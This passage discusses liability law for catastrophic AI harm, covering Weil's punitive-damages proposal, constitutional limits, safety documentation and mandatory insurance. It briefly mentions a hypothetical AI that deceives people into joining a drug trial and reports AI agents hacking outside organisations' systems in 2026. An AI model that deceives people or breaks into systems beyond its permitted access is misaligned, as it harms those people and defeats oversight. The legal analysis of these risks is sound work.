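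The main difficulty with catastrophic harm is that no company could pay for it. A developer with $100 billion in assets that risks causing $1 trillion in damage can lose only a tenth of that amount. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. The company may take too little care even under strict liability, because bankruptcy limits its loss.

Weil would address this with punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is

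$$0.002 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$2\ \text{billion}$$

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury put the chance at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $2 million each. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities precisely, but Weil answers that regulators must make similar estimates with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong.

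American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil's award is also 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because if a dangerous system causes a catastrophe without warning, there is no earlier lawsuit in which to punish its developer.

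Some accidents might provide such a warning. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026. A company could be able to pay for one hacked organisation's losses even if the incident revealed a much larger danger. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties now want to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse.

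Evidence would still be hard to obtain. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability. They propose systematic safety documentation, drawing on practices in nuclear energy and aviation software. Such records would help claimants after an accident and could help regulators prevent one.

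van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give tort law a supporting role beside regulation. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks in advance. That is the better approach for a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to pay, although regulators can also misjudge a new technology.

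Weil's own proposal includes a form of advance control. He would require developers to buy liability insurance in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still presenting this plan in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. Insurers would then decide which models reach the public, and many of them are still trying to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies.
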